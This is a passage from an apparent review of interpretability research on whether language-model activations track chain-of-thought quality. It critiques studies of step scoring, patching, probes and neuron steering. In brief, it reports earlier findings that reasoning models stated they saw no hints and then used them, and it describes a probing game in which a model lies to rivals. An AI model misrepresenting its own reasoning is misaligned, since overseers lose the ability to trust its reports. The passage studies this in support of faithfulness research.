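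Some low-scoring steps may matter more than their scores suggest, because the method makes the model answer immediately after the step. Early in a hard problem, the probability of the eventual answer may be close to zero whether or not the step is intact. A definition that the solution needs twenty steps later would then look decorative. This could partly explain why later steps scored higher on average. Zhao and colleagues accept that their method is approximate and can miss some ways a step affects the answer.

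The evidence on checking is more convincing. A correct check will change little if the answer is already right. But in some cases, when the researchers altered the earlier numbers and left a correct check in place, the model didn't use the check and followed the altered numbers to a wrong answer.

Nemotron3-Super-120B kept most of its accuracy when Zhao and colleagues removed the lowest-scoring half of the steps from its finished chains. The remaining steps may have contained the results of the deleted ones, though, so the model might still have needed the deleted steps while writing. Training on shortened chains tests this more directly. After training on 300 of them, a smaller Nemotron model still solved 88% of the MATH problems, while its average chain fell from 732 tokens to 488. The paper reports this as a 66% reduction, but its figures give 33%.

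Zhao and colleagues also looked for a direction in the model's activations that corresponds to the score. They subtracted the average activation at steps that scored zero from the average at high-scoring steps, and used the difference to steer the model. One test used cases where a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model had reached the right answer despite a false step in its chain. Adding the direction at that step made the answer wrong in 55% of cases on a set of American competition problems, compared with 4% for a random vector. The opposite test used cases where a false step had misled the model. Subtracting the direction corrected the answer in 55.7% of them, but a random vector also did so in 26.9%.

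The results were weaker for a Llama model, where adding the direction changed 17.6% of answers on the same problems. Increasing the model's attention to the step changed 24.8%. All these figures come from whichever layer worked best. Where the effect is strong, it suggests that the direction influences whether the model uses a step. Adding the direction can make the model follow a false step, so the direction doesn't represent whether a step is sound.

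### Right answers in the activations of failed chains

Activations may also contain useful information that never reaches the written answer. Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026) tested this with patching in *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*. They gave Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B each of GSM8K's 1,319 test questions twice, once asking for reasoning and once asking only for the final number. Llama answered 84.6% of the questions correctly with reasoning and 8.7% without it.

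The researchers then copied the running vector from one token of the chain into the answer-only run, at the same layer and at the last position of the prompt, and let the model continue from there. They repeated this for every token in the chain and about half of the layers.

At least one patch produced the right answer for 99.5% of the questions with Llama and 99.7% with Qwen. Llama's own chains had failed on 211 questions, and patching recovered the right answer from 205 of those chains (97%).

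One successful patch is a low bar when a chain of 150 tokens allows about 2,400 patches across 16 layers. In Llama's failed chains, a median of 8.1% of patches worked, which would be about 194 of the 2,400. Someone who didn't know the answer would have no obvious way to tell which patches had worked.

Mehrafarin and colleagues checked whether any disturbance would have the same effect. For 100 questions, they took the roughly 65,000 patches that had worked and replaced each vector with a random one of the same magnitude. Only 20.7% still gave the right answer, so the content of the vector mattered for most patches. But that is still about 13,500 successes, or an average of 135 per question. If these were spread across the questions, random vectors would also pass the "at least one patch" test on most of them.

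The patched runs also often contained new reasoning. Llama was right 62.5% of the time when it wrote out a full chain after the patch, but only 10.8% of the time when it gave just a final answer. Patches from the first quarter of the chain worked best, even though the model had usually not worked out much of the solution by then. Such a patch may simply switch the model back to step-by-step reasoning, which the answer-only prompt had told it to avoid, and the model may then solve the problem from scratch. Retrying the 211 failed questions the same number of times without patches would show how much the patches add.

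Some recoveries may be luck. In one, Llama replied only "12" to a question about the cost of birthday candles for two boys. The right answer was $12, but 12 was also the age of one of the boys.

Even if a vector contained part of the solution, the model had that vector during its original run and still answered wrongly. Patching moves the vector to another position under another prompt, where later layers may use it differently. A successful patch therefore shows how the model can use the vector, but not whether it used it that way while writing the chain. Mehrafarin and colleagues similarly say that the useful information in failed chains was neither dominant nor consistently carried forward.

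They also found that patches worked more often when the original chain had reached the right answer. When a right chain was compared with a wrong one, the right chain had the larger share of successful patches in about 82% of pairs. But the two chains in each pair answered different questions, and an easy question makes both the original chain and the patched run more likely to succeed. We therefore can't tell from this result whether patching success is related to the quality of the reasoning, the correctness of the answer, or the difficulty of the question.

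### Can an incomplete chain still be evidence?

Tests like the one by Turpin and colleagues treat a chain as unfaithful if it leaves out something that influenced the answer. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) objects that a short text can't record everything a network computes, so a chain may be incomplete without being unfaithful.

Researchers gave three small models hints such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B" and examined the cases where a model switched to the suggested answer. At least 80% of the chains of thought in these cases didn't mention the hint. But when they replaced these chains with three dots, the answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in up to 60% in one. They also found that part of a hint's influence can pass through a chain that never mentions it.

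So at least some of these chains helped determine the answer, rather than justifying one that was already fixed. But a chain can affect the answer and still omit the original reason for it. For example, a hint could lead the model to write a one-sided argument for B that never mentions the hint, and that argument could then lead it to choose B.

Zaman and Srivastava also sampled many chains for each question. For Gemma 3 4B, the chance that at least one of 16 chains mentioned the professor was close to 90%. They take this as a sign that single chains are incomplete, leaving out a hint that the model can mention in other attempts. Sampling more chains hardly raised the chance of a mention when the hint was in the prompt's metadata or marked with black squares.

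A model can score high on this measure and still often omit the hint. If each chain independently has a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, the chance that at least one of 16 does is 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or about 89%. Someone who reads only one chain would still find no mention of it 87% of the time.

Zaman and Srivastava claim only that leaving out a hint doesn't prove that a chain is unfaithful, and their results support that. But some chains are false, not just incomplete. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes earlier work in which reasoning models wrote that they saw no hints in the question and then used the hints it contained.

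## What would show that an internal unit tracks quality rather than correctness?

Researchers can also look for an internal unit, such as a neuron or a learned feature, that is more active in good chains than in bad ones. Such units are easy to find because even one that tracks only answer correctness will be more active in good chains, which usually end in right answers. The tests below are for soundness, one aspect of quality, but most also work for completeness or efficiency.

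### An invented example with 1,000 chains

Suppose a model writes 1,000 chains with the made-up counts below. One unit has an activation of 1 when the answer is right and 0 otherwise, and another has an activation of 1 when the chain is sound and 0 otherwise.

| Chains | Number | Correctness unit | Soundness unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer, sound | 600 | 1 | 1 |
| Right answer, flawed | 100 | 1 | 0 |
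| Wrong answer, sound | 20 | 0 | 1 |
| Wrong answer, flawed | 280 | 0 | 0 |

The correctness unit averages 600/620 = 0.97 on sound chains and 100/380 = 0.26 on flawed ones. It detects soundness with an AUROC of 0.85, so anyone who compared only sound and flawed chains would mistake it for a soundness unit. But it averages 1 on both sound and flawed chains among the 700 with right answers, and 0 on both among the 300 with wrong answers.

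Conversely, a search for units that track correctness would wrongly pick out the soundness unit, because it averages 0.86 on right answers and 0.07 on wrong ones. But it is 1 on every sound chain and 0 on every flawed one, whether the answer is right or wrong. The two units differ on only 120 of the 1,000 chains.

Comparing sound and flawed chains among both right and wrong answers is useful because some units may respond only when a chain is both right and sound. Such units would distinguish sound from flawed chains among right answers but not among wrong ones. Restricting the data to right answers can also create a misleading difference. A flawed chain needs some help to reach the right answer, such as a memorized result, so a unit that tracks recall could be more active in the 100 right but flawed chains than in the 600 right and sound ones, and could be mistaken for a flaw detector. Wrong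 answers would be a useful check on this, but the check is weak because only 20 of them have sound chains.

### Controlling for both labels

Real activations are noisy, so researchers can fit a regression that includes both labels:

*a*ᵢ = *β*₀ + *β*₁*S*ᵢ + *β*₂*C*ᵢ + *β*₃*S*ᵢ*C*ᵢ + *e*ᵢ

Here *a*ᵢ is the unit's activation on chain *i*, *S*ᵢ is 1 if the chain is sound, *C*ᵢ is 1 if its answer is right, and *e*ᵢ is noise. The difference in activation between sound and flawed chains is *β*₁ among wrong answers and *β*₁ + *β*₃ among right ones. Only *β*₂ is nonzero for the correctness unit, and only *β*₁ is nonzero for the soundness unit.

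If the difference is about the same in both answer classes, a partial correlation puts it in one number:

*r*(*a*, *S* | *C*) = [*r*(*a*, *S*) − *r*(*a*, *C*) × *r*(*S*, *C*)] / √[(1 − *r*(*a*, *C*)²)(1 − *r*(*S*, *C*)²)]

In the example, soundness and correctness have a correlation of 0.75. A noisy unit that tracks only correctness, with a correlation of 0.60, will also have a correlation of 0.60 × 0.75 = 0.45 with soundness. The numerator of the formula is then zero, and so is the partial correlation. If the unit instead tracks only soundness, also at 0.60, the partial correlation is 0.45.

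This control increases the variance of the estimated soundness effect by a factor of 1/(1 − 0.75²), or about 2.3, so the 1,000 chains are only as informative as about 440 would be if soundness and correctness were uncorrelated.

### Controlling for difficulty

*ProcessBench* found that chains with right answers are more often flawed when the question is hard. A unit that tracks difficulty could therefore separate sound from flawed chains even when all of them reach the right answer. It helps here too to compare chains within each question, as Feng and colleagues did, but now the comparison should be between a sound and a flawed chain that both reach the right answer.

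In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, Kirin (2026) trained a probe to predict whether a small model would answer logic puzzles correctly. The probe used the model's activations over the first 48 tokens of its reasoning, before it had stated an answer. On 1,164 questions, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.683. A baseline that used token probabilities and simple facts about the question, such as the number of rules, did almost as well, at 0.681.

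Kirin then paired right and wrong answers to the same question. The probe scored the right answer higher in 74% of 73 pairs, compared with 52% for the baseline, so the probe was detecting something besides difficulty. But a simple classifier that saw only the words of the prompt and the same 48 tokens reached 75%. The probe's success also came mostly from pairs in which the model reached its wrong answer sooner than its right one.

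### Length, style and wording

Researchers can match sound and flawed chains on length and style, or add these variables to the regression. They can also test whether a probe does better than a classifier that uses only the text. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) built such a classifier from eleven visible features, including sentence length and how often the model checked its work. It predicted whether answers were right with an AUROC of 0.77 for one Qwen3 model and 0.78 for another, while the probe reached 0.81 for both. Both gains were smaller than the 0.05 that the researchers had set in advance as the minimum useful gain.

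Matching can also remove too much. If some chains are sound because the model checked and corrected a step, controlling for the amount of checking will hide part of the difference researchers want to measure.

Rewording is another test, because it can change a chain's style without changing its soundness. A unit that tracks soundness should respond similarly to "divide both numbers by 16" and "take out the common factor of 16." Related work gives reason for caution. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) found a direction for honesty whose AUROC fell from at least 0.9997 on familiar wording to between 0.52 and 0.59 on paraphrased questions.

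A fall like this may mean only that the old probe doesn't fit the new wording. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) therefore retrained their probes on statements they had altered by adding typos, changing the word order or translating them. True and false statements were still harder to separate than in their original form, so the activations themselves had changed.

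*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports a better result, with an AUROC of 0.926 for identifying which paraphrased answers to held-out questions are right. However, most of its paraphrases only add a phrase such as "Simply put" before the answer, which makes the test much easier.

A candidate unit should also separate sound from flawed reasoning in new domains. If it does so in algebra but not in physics, it may be tracking something narrower than soundness, such as illegal cancellation.

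### The model's own verdict

A unit may also track whether the model accepts a chain as sound, rather than whether the chain is sound. In *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, researchers had GPT-oss-20B grade solutions with right answers, some of which they had edited to make the reasoning invalid. They trained a probe only on sound solutions that the model accepted and flawed ones that it rejected. The probe was about 89% accurate on new solutions of these two kinds, but below 50% on flawed solutions that the model had accepted.

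The researchers conclude that right answers can corrupt the model's representation of flawed reasoning. But a probe that read only the model's verdict would fail in the same way, because verdict and soundness agreed on every training example. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, calls this perfect aliasing. It would also occur in the invented example if someone trained a probe on only the 880 chains where soundness and correctness agree. On the other 120 the two labels are opposites, so the probe's AUROCs for soundness and correctness must add up to 1, and a very low score for one is the same result as a very high score for the other.

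The remedy is to train the probe on cases where the labels differ. Jayabahu had models play a game in which they should tell an ally a secret bit (0 or 1) and tell a rival the opposite. With a model that always lied to rivals, a probe trained only on ally trials had an AUROC of 0.006 for the true bit on rival trials. A probe trained on both kinds of trial reached 1.000, but it also had about twice as much training data, so separating the labels may not account for the whole gain.

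*An Enigma of Artificial Reason* made a similar check by training a second probe on all its groups of solutions. That probe still did no better than about chance on the flawed solutions that the model had accepted. This is better evidence that a simple probe couldn't detect whether the reasoning was sound in those cases.

### Natural and artificial flaws

Strong models produce few of the chains these comparisons need. *ProcessBench* found flawed chains behind 3.5% of right answers on school-level math problems. At that rate, collecting 100 of them would mean checking about 2,900 right answers, and finding a sound chain on the same question to compare with each one would take more work. Sound chains with wrong answers are rarer still. Kirin had trouble finding enough wrong answers of any kind on GSM8K, where the model was right about 94% of the time, and had only 21 left for the test, fewer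 than the preset minimum of 30.

Adding flaws artificially can make up for a shortage of flawed examples. *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* uses four kinds of edit: removing a premise from the question, shuffling the steps, deleting an essential step, and replacing the argument with a circular one. Each edited solution has an unedited version to compare it with.

But each edit leaves traces that a unit could detect without representing soundness. Deleting a step shortens the text, and shuffling puts results before the work that produced them. A language model wrote the circular arguments, and one cites a made-up "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium." The labels can also be debatable, since people grading the solutions did little better than chance when the flaw was a missing step.

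To control for these traces, researchers could make harmless edits to sound chains, such as deleting a redundant step or swapping two independent ones. A soundness unit shouldn't respond to these edits. A harder problem is that the model is reading an altered text instead of writing its own. A unit that responds to an inserted mistake might not respond when the model makes the same mistake itself, since the model presumably treated that step as plausible.

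### From correlation to use

Findings about internal activity can support three claims of increasing strength. The weakest is that a unit's activation correlates with quality. A stronger claim is that a probe can predict quality from the activations of many units, including in chains for questions that were not in its training data. The strongest is that the model uses this information when generating text.

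Even a correlation between a unit and soundness can arise by chance when researchers test thousands of units. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) used a sparse autoencoder with 32,768 features for a single layer of a small model. If none of these features tracked soundness, testing each one at the usual 5% level would still give about 1,640 false discoveries.

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, here 0.05/32,768, or about 0.0000015. With 600 sound and 100 flawed chains, the standard error of the difference in mean activation is √(1/600 + 1/100) ≈ 0.108 standard deviations. To be significant, the difference must be about 0.21 standard deviations for a unit chosen in advance and about 0.52 for one found by searching all 32,768.

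The Benjamini-Hochberg method is less strict, because it limits the expected share of false discoveries among the selected units. Researchers rank the *m* p-values from smallest to largest and find the largest rank *k* whose p-value is at most *kq*/*m*, where *q* is the share they will tolerate. They keep every unit up to that rank. With *q* = 0.1, the threshold at rank 100 is about 0.0003.

Enkhbayar instead looked for features that track whether a movie review is positive. Each feature was compared with a synthetic copy, called a knockoff, that had the same correlations to other features but no link of its own to the label. Of the 512 most active features, 129 beat their copies by enough to pass at *q* = 0.1, a threshold meant to keep the expected share of false discoveries to at most 10%. That limit depends on how realistic the copies are, and Enkhbayar drew them from a normal distribution,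 which is a doubtful match for features that are often inactive.

Corrections of this kind don't address confounding. The correctness unit in the invented example would pass all of them, because its correlation with soundness is real.

A probe for soundness should also do clearly better on the trained network than on one with random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports a test in which sentiment appeared to be detectable in a language model with random weights, both from uncorrected correlations and with a probe. The title refers to a brain-scanning study in which a dead fish seemed to respond to photographs of people because the analysis hadn't corrected for multiple comparisons. That correction should remove the weak correlations, but a probe can still do better than chance on a random network because the activations depend on the words in the text.

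### Control tasks and held-out questions

A probe can have thousands of adjustable weights, so it may memorize its training examples. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, introduced a test for this. They studied probes that identify a word's part of speech, and built a control task by giving each distinct word a random label. They then measured

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

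A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on a control task with random labels, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The hidden-layer probe's high accuracy on the real task is weaker evidence about the activations because that probe could learn random labels almost as well.

For chains of thought, one could flip a coin for each question and label all of its chains with the result. If a probe trained on these labels can predict the label of a new chain for the same question, it has learned to recognize the question. Recognizing the question can also inflate the probe's soundness score when some questions get more sound chains than others. Kirin reports that an earlier paper on the same model had a leak of this kind, because a random split put examples built from the same item in both the training and test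 sets.

Holding out whole questions prevents this. It also makes the coin-flip task impossible, since the training data contains no information about a new question's label. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) gives a similar reason for skipping control tasks when the training and test words don't overlap.

Shuffled labels can still reveal problems elsewhere in the analysis, such as reporting only the best of many layers. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) used probes to predict whether a model's sampled answers would disagree. They required the probes to beat 20 versions trained on shuffled labels and a classifier given only the question's words. In 12 of 24 combinations of model and task, the probe did no better than the word-based classifier at the first layer where the probe seemed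 to work.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that choosing probes by selectivity favors ones that are bad at memorizing, even when a more complex probe would read the activations better. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that control accuracy also fell when a random model replaced the trained one, so control accuracy depends on the model as well as the probe.

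High selectivity also doesn't show that a probe reads soundness rather than correctness. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, treats high selectivity as a sign that the activations encode the target property. But a probe that read only correctness would give the right soundness label for 880 of the 1,000 invented chains, or 88%. If it scored 50% on labels assigned by coin flip, its selectivity would still be fairly high, at 38 points.

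### What steering and patching can show

*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews work in which probes learned to predict properties that the model's task didn't require. Researchers therefore have to intervene on a model's activations to show that it uses a property.

Patching is most informative when the two runs differ in only one respect. In *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, researchers took flawed solutions that a model had accepted and made versions in which the final answer was too high by 1. They copied the activations at the answer from the altered run into the original one, which flipped 52% to 86% of the verdicts across four models. Because only the answer differed between the runs, the result shows that the answer influenced the verdict, but it can't show that the model represents the quality of the reasoning.

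Steering results are harder to interpret when the measured outcome is accuracy. Suppose that steering along a direction raises the number of right answers in the invented example from 700 to 750. All 50 new right answers could come from flawed chains that previously ended in wrong answers. The number of sound chains would still be 620, while the share of right answers with flawed reasoning would rise from 14% to 20%. This might happen if, for instance, steering helped the model recall answers.

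Even if the new right answers came from sound chains, the direction might only make the model write more steps or check its work more often, which can improve reasoning without the direction representing reasoning quality. Researchers would need to grade the steered chains without seeing the answers, record how their length and style changed, and repeat the test with random directions of the same size.

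An intervention that doesn't improve accuracy isn't decisive either. Kirin steered a model along directions taken from probes and the answers didn't improve, but other directions or strengths might have worked. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that networks often have several pathways to the same behavior, so disabling one may change nothing even if the model normally uses it.

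A better test would keep the answer fixed. Researchers could compare two runs in which a model simplifies 16/64 to 1/4, one by dividing the top and bottom by 16 and the other by striking out the sixes. They would copy the activation vector from just after the sixes are struck out into the other run, just after the division. If the model then rejects the correct division, but doesn't when the vector comes from another valid solution, the copied vector probably carries something the model uses to judge the step. That information might be specific to striking out digits, so the researchers would have to repeat the test with other kinds of flaw.

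## Which neurons behave differently in good and bad chains?

Some neurons are more active when a chain leads to a right answer than when it leads to a wrong one, and changing them can raise or lower a model's accuracy. But all the studies that found these neurons used answer correctness to choose or test them. None compared sound and flawed chains that reached the same answer, so the neurons' activity may reflect only whether the answer is right.

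### Neurons for arithmetic words

*An Investigation of Neuron Activation as a Unified Lens to Explain Chain-of-Thought* (Rai and Yao, 2024) describes an early search for feed-forward neurons related to arithmetic in Llama2-7B. Each such neuron adds a vector to the running vector, making some words more likely to come next. Rai and Yao selected neurons that promoted words such as "plus" or "therefore", rather than comparing chains, and GPT-4 judged whether each neuron's list of words matched a concept. This gave 113 neurons, including 65 for logical connectors and 18 for addition.

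They also tested whether false arithmetic changed the neurons' activity by giving the model eight worked examples, either with correct results or with false ones such as "21 − 15 = 1". The neurons ranked among the ten most active in their layer 1,119 times with the correct examples and 1,139 times with the false ones. Their average activation was nearly the same, at 2.51 and 2.47. These neurons seem to respond to arithmetic whether or not it is right, at least when the model reads it in a prompt.

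### How Tang and colleagues chose their neurons

In *Enhancing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Neuron Activation Differential Analysis*, Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) compared whole chains instead. They sampled several chains for each problem in the training set of MATH, which covers seven areas of competition mathematics, and sorted them by whether the answer was right. They then read the chains with right answers and removed any with faulty steps. They don't report how many they removed.

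Next, they fed the chains to the model and recorded each feed-forward neuron's average activation strength in the good chains, *m*⁺, and in the bad ones, *m*⁻. They ranked the neurons by the ratio

*r* = *m*⁺/*m*⁻,

took the top 10%, and kept those above a fixed threshold. When they varied the other settings, this threshold was 1.15, meaning that a neuron had to be at least 15% stronger in the good chains.

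Reading the chains improved the good group by removing lucky guesses, but those were the chains that could best separate soundness from correctness. In the invented set of 1,000 chains, the good group would be the 600 sound chains with right answers, and the bad group would be the 300 chains with wrong answers. The correctness unit averages 1 in the good group and 0 in the bad group, and the soundness unit averages 1 and 0.07, so both would pass easily.

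If the researchers had moved the 100 flawed chains with right answers into the bad group, the correctness unit's ratio would have been 4 and the soundness unit's would have been 20. Comparing those 100 chains directly with the 600 sound ones would have been better still, because all 700 chains have right answers.

The averages also combine chains from different problems, so a neuron that responds to some feature of easy problems could get a high ratio. Some of the neurons that the method linked only to geometry promote words such as "sphere" and "radius". These neurons might activate more strongly in good chains because those chains use the relevant formula or because the sphere problems were easier. Comparing good and bad chains for the same problem would rule out the second explanation.

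### What the ratio favors

Tang and colleagues chose a ratio because typical activation strength varies between layers, making it hard to set one difference threshold for all of them. But ratios are unreliable when the averages are close to zero or negative. Here are five made-up neurons.

| Neuron | Good chains | Bad chains | Difference | Ratio | Passes 1.15? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.20 | 2.00 | +0.20 | 1.10 | No |
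| B | 0.0012 | 0.0010 | +0.0002 | 1.20 | Yes |
| C | −0.24 | −0.20 | −0.04 | 1.20 | Yes |
| D | −0.20 | −0.24 | +0.04 | 0.83 | No |
| E | 0.15 | −0.15 | +0.30 | −1.00 | No |

Neuron B passes because of a tiny difference that could easily be noise, while A fails despite a difference 1,000 times larger. C passes even though its activation is lower in good chains. E changes the most but has a negative ratio.

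Negative averages may not have arisen in practice, because the pseudocode in the paper's appendix averages an "L2 norm", which measures an activation's size and ignores its sign. Small averages would still cause problems. With this norm, C would pass because its activation is farther from zero in good chains, and E would have a ratio of about 1 if its activation stayed close to its average.

The pseudocode also doesn't define how to average the norm over a chain's tokens. A plain average of absolute values wouldn't change just because a chain is longer. But if the method divides the square root of the summed squares by the number of tokens, longer chains get lower values. If bad chains were 35% longer, every neuron would then have a ratio of about 1.16, even if its typical activation were the same in both groups.

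The paper reports a peak in the ratios at about 1.16 when it compares good chains with bad ones, and no such peak when it compares chains of the same quality. The researchers take the peak as support for their method, but it could also come from a difference in length between the chains, or from the selection itself if the plot shows only neurons that passed a threshold of 1.15. Measuring the same neurons on new chains of matched length would help settle this.

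### Amplifying the selected neurons

To test whether these neurons affect accuracy, Tang and colleagues multiplied the neurons' activations by 1.1 while each model worked on 5,000 MATH test problems. As a control, they amplified the same number of randomly chosen neurons. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for the five instruction-tuned models.

| Model | Unchanged | Random neurons | Selected neurons | Gain in points | Relative gain |
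|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 28.74 | 28.57 | 31.28 | 2.54 | 8.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 47.71 | 47.35 | 50.11 | 2.40 | 5.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.20 | 47.43 | 50.13 | 1.93 | 4.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 14.59 | 14.61 | 17.03 | 2.44 | 16.7% |
| Qwen Math 2.5 | 75.05 | 75.00 | 76.91 | 1.86 | 2.5% |

The paper's introduction reports an average relative improvement of 2.4%, but that figure matches the percentage-point gain for one model, Llama 3.2 3B. Across the five models, the average gain is 2.2 percentage points, or 7.4% in relative terms.

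For Llama 3.2 3B, a gain of 2.4 points means about 120 more correct answers. Gains of similar size in five models are unlikely to be chance, and accuracy rose in 34 of the 35 combinations of model and subject. Three other ways of choosing neurons did worse. The best of them chose neurons that were active in good chains but not in bad ones, and it changed accuracy by between −0.07 and +0.92 points.

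The true gains may be somewhat smaller than reported. The researchers tried several thresholds and amplification factors on Llama 3.2 3B, and the paper lists a single pool of problems for both development and testing. If they chose the settings on the test problems, the scores will be slightly too high. The two larger Llama models also have identical scores after amplification in both geometry and intermediate algebra, which may be a coincidence or a copying error in the table.

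Even if the gains are entirely real, they are in the number of correct answers, and the researchers didn't grade the new chains. Amplifying the neurons could have improved the reasoning, helped the model recall formulas, or helped it avoid arithmetic mistakes. Amplification also slightly improved results on two sets of general reasoning questions, so the effect isn't limited to mathematics.

### Steering when failure seems likely

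Dong, Yan and colleagues (2026) say in *Identifying and Transferring Reasoning-Critical Neurons* that the earlier method "achieves limited performance gains". Their method, AdaRAS, labels chains only by whether the answer is right, but pairs each right chain with a wrong one for the same question. This removes differences between questions within each pair, though the two chains may still differ in length, approach and style.

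For each neuron, AdaRAS averages the activation over all tokens of each chain and calculates

*S* = average over pairs of (mean in right chain − mean in wrong chain).

It keeps only neurons whose average is positive in one group and negative in the other, then takes the 50 with the largest differences. Selecting by ratio would miss such neurons, like E in the made-up table, so the two methods could select very different neurons from the same chains.

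AdaRAS adds a multiple of *S* to each selected neuron's activation at every token the model generates, but only when a separate classifier predicts that the model will fail. The classifier predicted failure on AIME problems with an AUROC of 0.83. It uses activations from the prompt, before any chain exists, so its predictions must depend on the question, or the model's ability to answer it, rather than the quality of a chain.

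The headline result is a gain of more than 13 points on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 for Qwen3-1.7B. After setting some problems aside to find the neurons, the researchers had 23 and 22 left for testing. The gains were from 11 to 14 right answers and from 9 to 12, or three problems each. Steering random neurons lowered both scores by three problems, so changes of this size can come from disturbing the model. The results on larger sets are better evidence, but the gains are smaller:

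| Test set | Problems | Right without steering | Right with AdaRAS | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME-Extend | 150 | 71 | 79 | 5.3 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 424 | 432 | 1.6 |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 1,165 | 1,175 | 0.8 |

All these tests used greedy decoding, in which the model always writes the most probable token. Dong and colleagues also tested a 4-billion-parameter model with its recommended sampling settings, averaging over four runs. On AIME 2025, steering raised accuracy from 63.6% to 77.3% with greedy decoding, but only from 75.0% to 76.1% with sampling. Much of the benefit may therefore come from offsetting the harm greedy decoding does to this model.

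The neurons may not be specific to one subject. Steering those found on AIME problems also improved results on programming tasks, by about as much as steering neurons found on the programming tasks themselves. Steering didn't make the chains consistently longer or shorter, so a change in length probably doesn't explain the gains.

The researchers suggest that their steering directions carry signals about whether a solution satisfies the problem's constraints. Right answers alone don't establish this, as one of their examples shows. In a problem about a rhombus centered on the origin with its corners on the hyperbola *x*²/20 − *y*²/24 = 1, steering changes the model's answer from 80 to the correct 480. But the abridged chain in the paper places one corner at (0, *d*), which violates the problem's constraints because no point on the hyperbola has *x* = 0.

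The mistake may have come from abridging the chain, because the chain's next value, *d*² = 600/11, is right if *d* is the corner's *y*-coordinate. Still, the printed chain contains a false step and reaches the right answer, and AdaRAS would count it as a success.

Dong and colleagues also trained a probe on the activations just before an answer to predict whether the answer was right. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.76 for Qwen3-1.7B on 120 chains from 15 AIME problems. Each problem had four right and four wrong chains, so the probe couldn't predict the label just by recognizing the problem. But they split the chains at random, so chains for the same problem could be in both the training and test sets. All the right chains for a problem lead to the same number, and the probe might have learned to recognize that number.

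### Why right answers activate fewer neurons

Some studies look at how many neurons are active instead of which ones. In *Do LLMs Signal When They're Right?*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) sampled 64 chains for each AIME 2024 problem from a small Qwen3 reasoning model. The chains with right answers activated substantially fewer neurons than those with wrong answers.

This result depends on how they counted. For each token, they calculated how much each feed-forward neuron contributed to the score of the token that the model wrote, and treated roughly the top 500 neurons as active. A chain's count is the number of different neurons that were active at any point:

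count = |*N*₁ ∪ *N*₂ ∪ … ∪ *N*ₜ|,

where *N*ⱼ is the set of active neurons at token *j*. Since each token has about the same number of active neurons, a low count doesn't mean that less of the network was active at once. It means that the model kept using the same neurons.

The count never falls as a chain gets longer, and wrong answers often come from longer chains, so length alone could give those chains higher totals. Chen and colleagues therefore compared chains after the same number of tokens, and the chains with right answers still had lower counts.

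They also used the count to choose a chain after only 32 tokens, when all the candidates were the same length and answered the same question. At that point, the count can range from about 500, if every token uses the same neurons, to about 16,000, if no two tokens share any. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on the 60 problems of AIME 2024 and 2025.

| Model | Average chain | Lowest count at 32 tokens | Lowest count, whole chain | Most common answer |
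|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Think | 74.6 | 80.0 | 85.0 | 86.7 |
| R1-Qwen3-8B | 70.6 | 76.7 | 75.0 | 78.3 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 51.7 | 61.7 | 61.7 | 66.7 |

The gains at 32 tokens can't come from length. They could be partly due to chance, since picking one chain at random for each of 60 problems gives a score with a standard deviation of up to about 6 points. All three models improved, which makes chance less likely, but they answered the same problems.

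In the first 32 tokens, a model usually does little more than restate the question or announce a plan. A chain that repeats words from the question may have a lower neuron count than one that introduces new words. Counting the distinct words in each opening would show whether the neurons provide any information beyond the text itself. For whole chains, there is no comparison with simply choosing the shortest one, which Feng and colleagues found to help most models.

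The pattern also failed on programming tasks. Choosing the whole chain with the lowest count gave lower accuracy than an average chain in seven of nine combinations of model and test set. The researchers suggest that this is because programming allows more valid solutions and draws on more kinds of knowledge. That seems reasonable, but it means a low count can't be a general sign of good reasoning.

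Neuron agreement decoding is named after a different rule, which picks the chain whose active neurons most resemble those of the other chains. The similarity of two chains is the number of active neurons they share divided by the number active in either. Two chains with 4 and 5 active neurons, 3 of them shared, have a similarity of 3/6 = 0.5. On AIME, the version of this rule that uses each chain's nearest neighbors scored 85.0%, 78.3% and 55.0% for the three models, and it never beat choosing the most common answer.

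This kind of agreement is useful for programs, which may have no common answer to count. But chains that follow the same method probably use similar words and therefore activate similar sets of neurons, whether or not the method is valid. If most chains simplified 16/64 by the invalid method of striking out the sixes, the rule would probably select one of them.

### "Value" neurons and the chance of success

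Researchers can also search for neurons using rollout values, which estimate a model's chance of reaching the right answer from a given prefix. Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, describe "value neurons" that predict this chance and "dopamine neurons" that predict how it changes from one paragraph to the next. The names come from an analogy with reward signals in the brain. In this paper, "neuron" means a single number in the running vector, not a feed-forward neuron as in the other studies.

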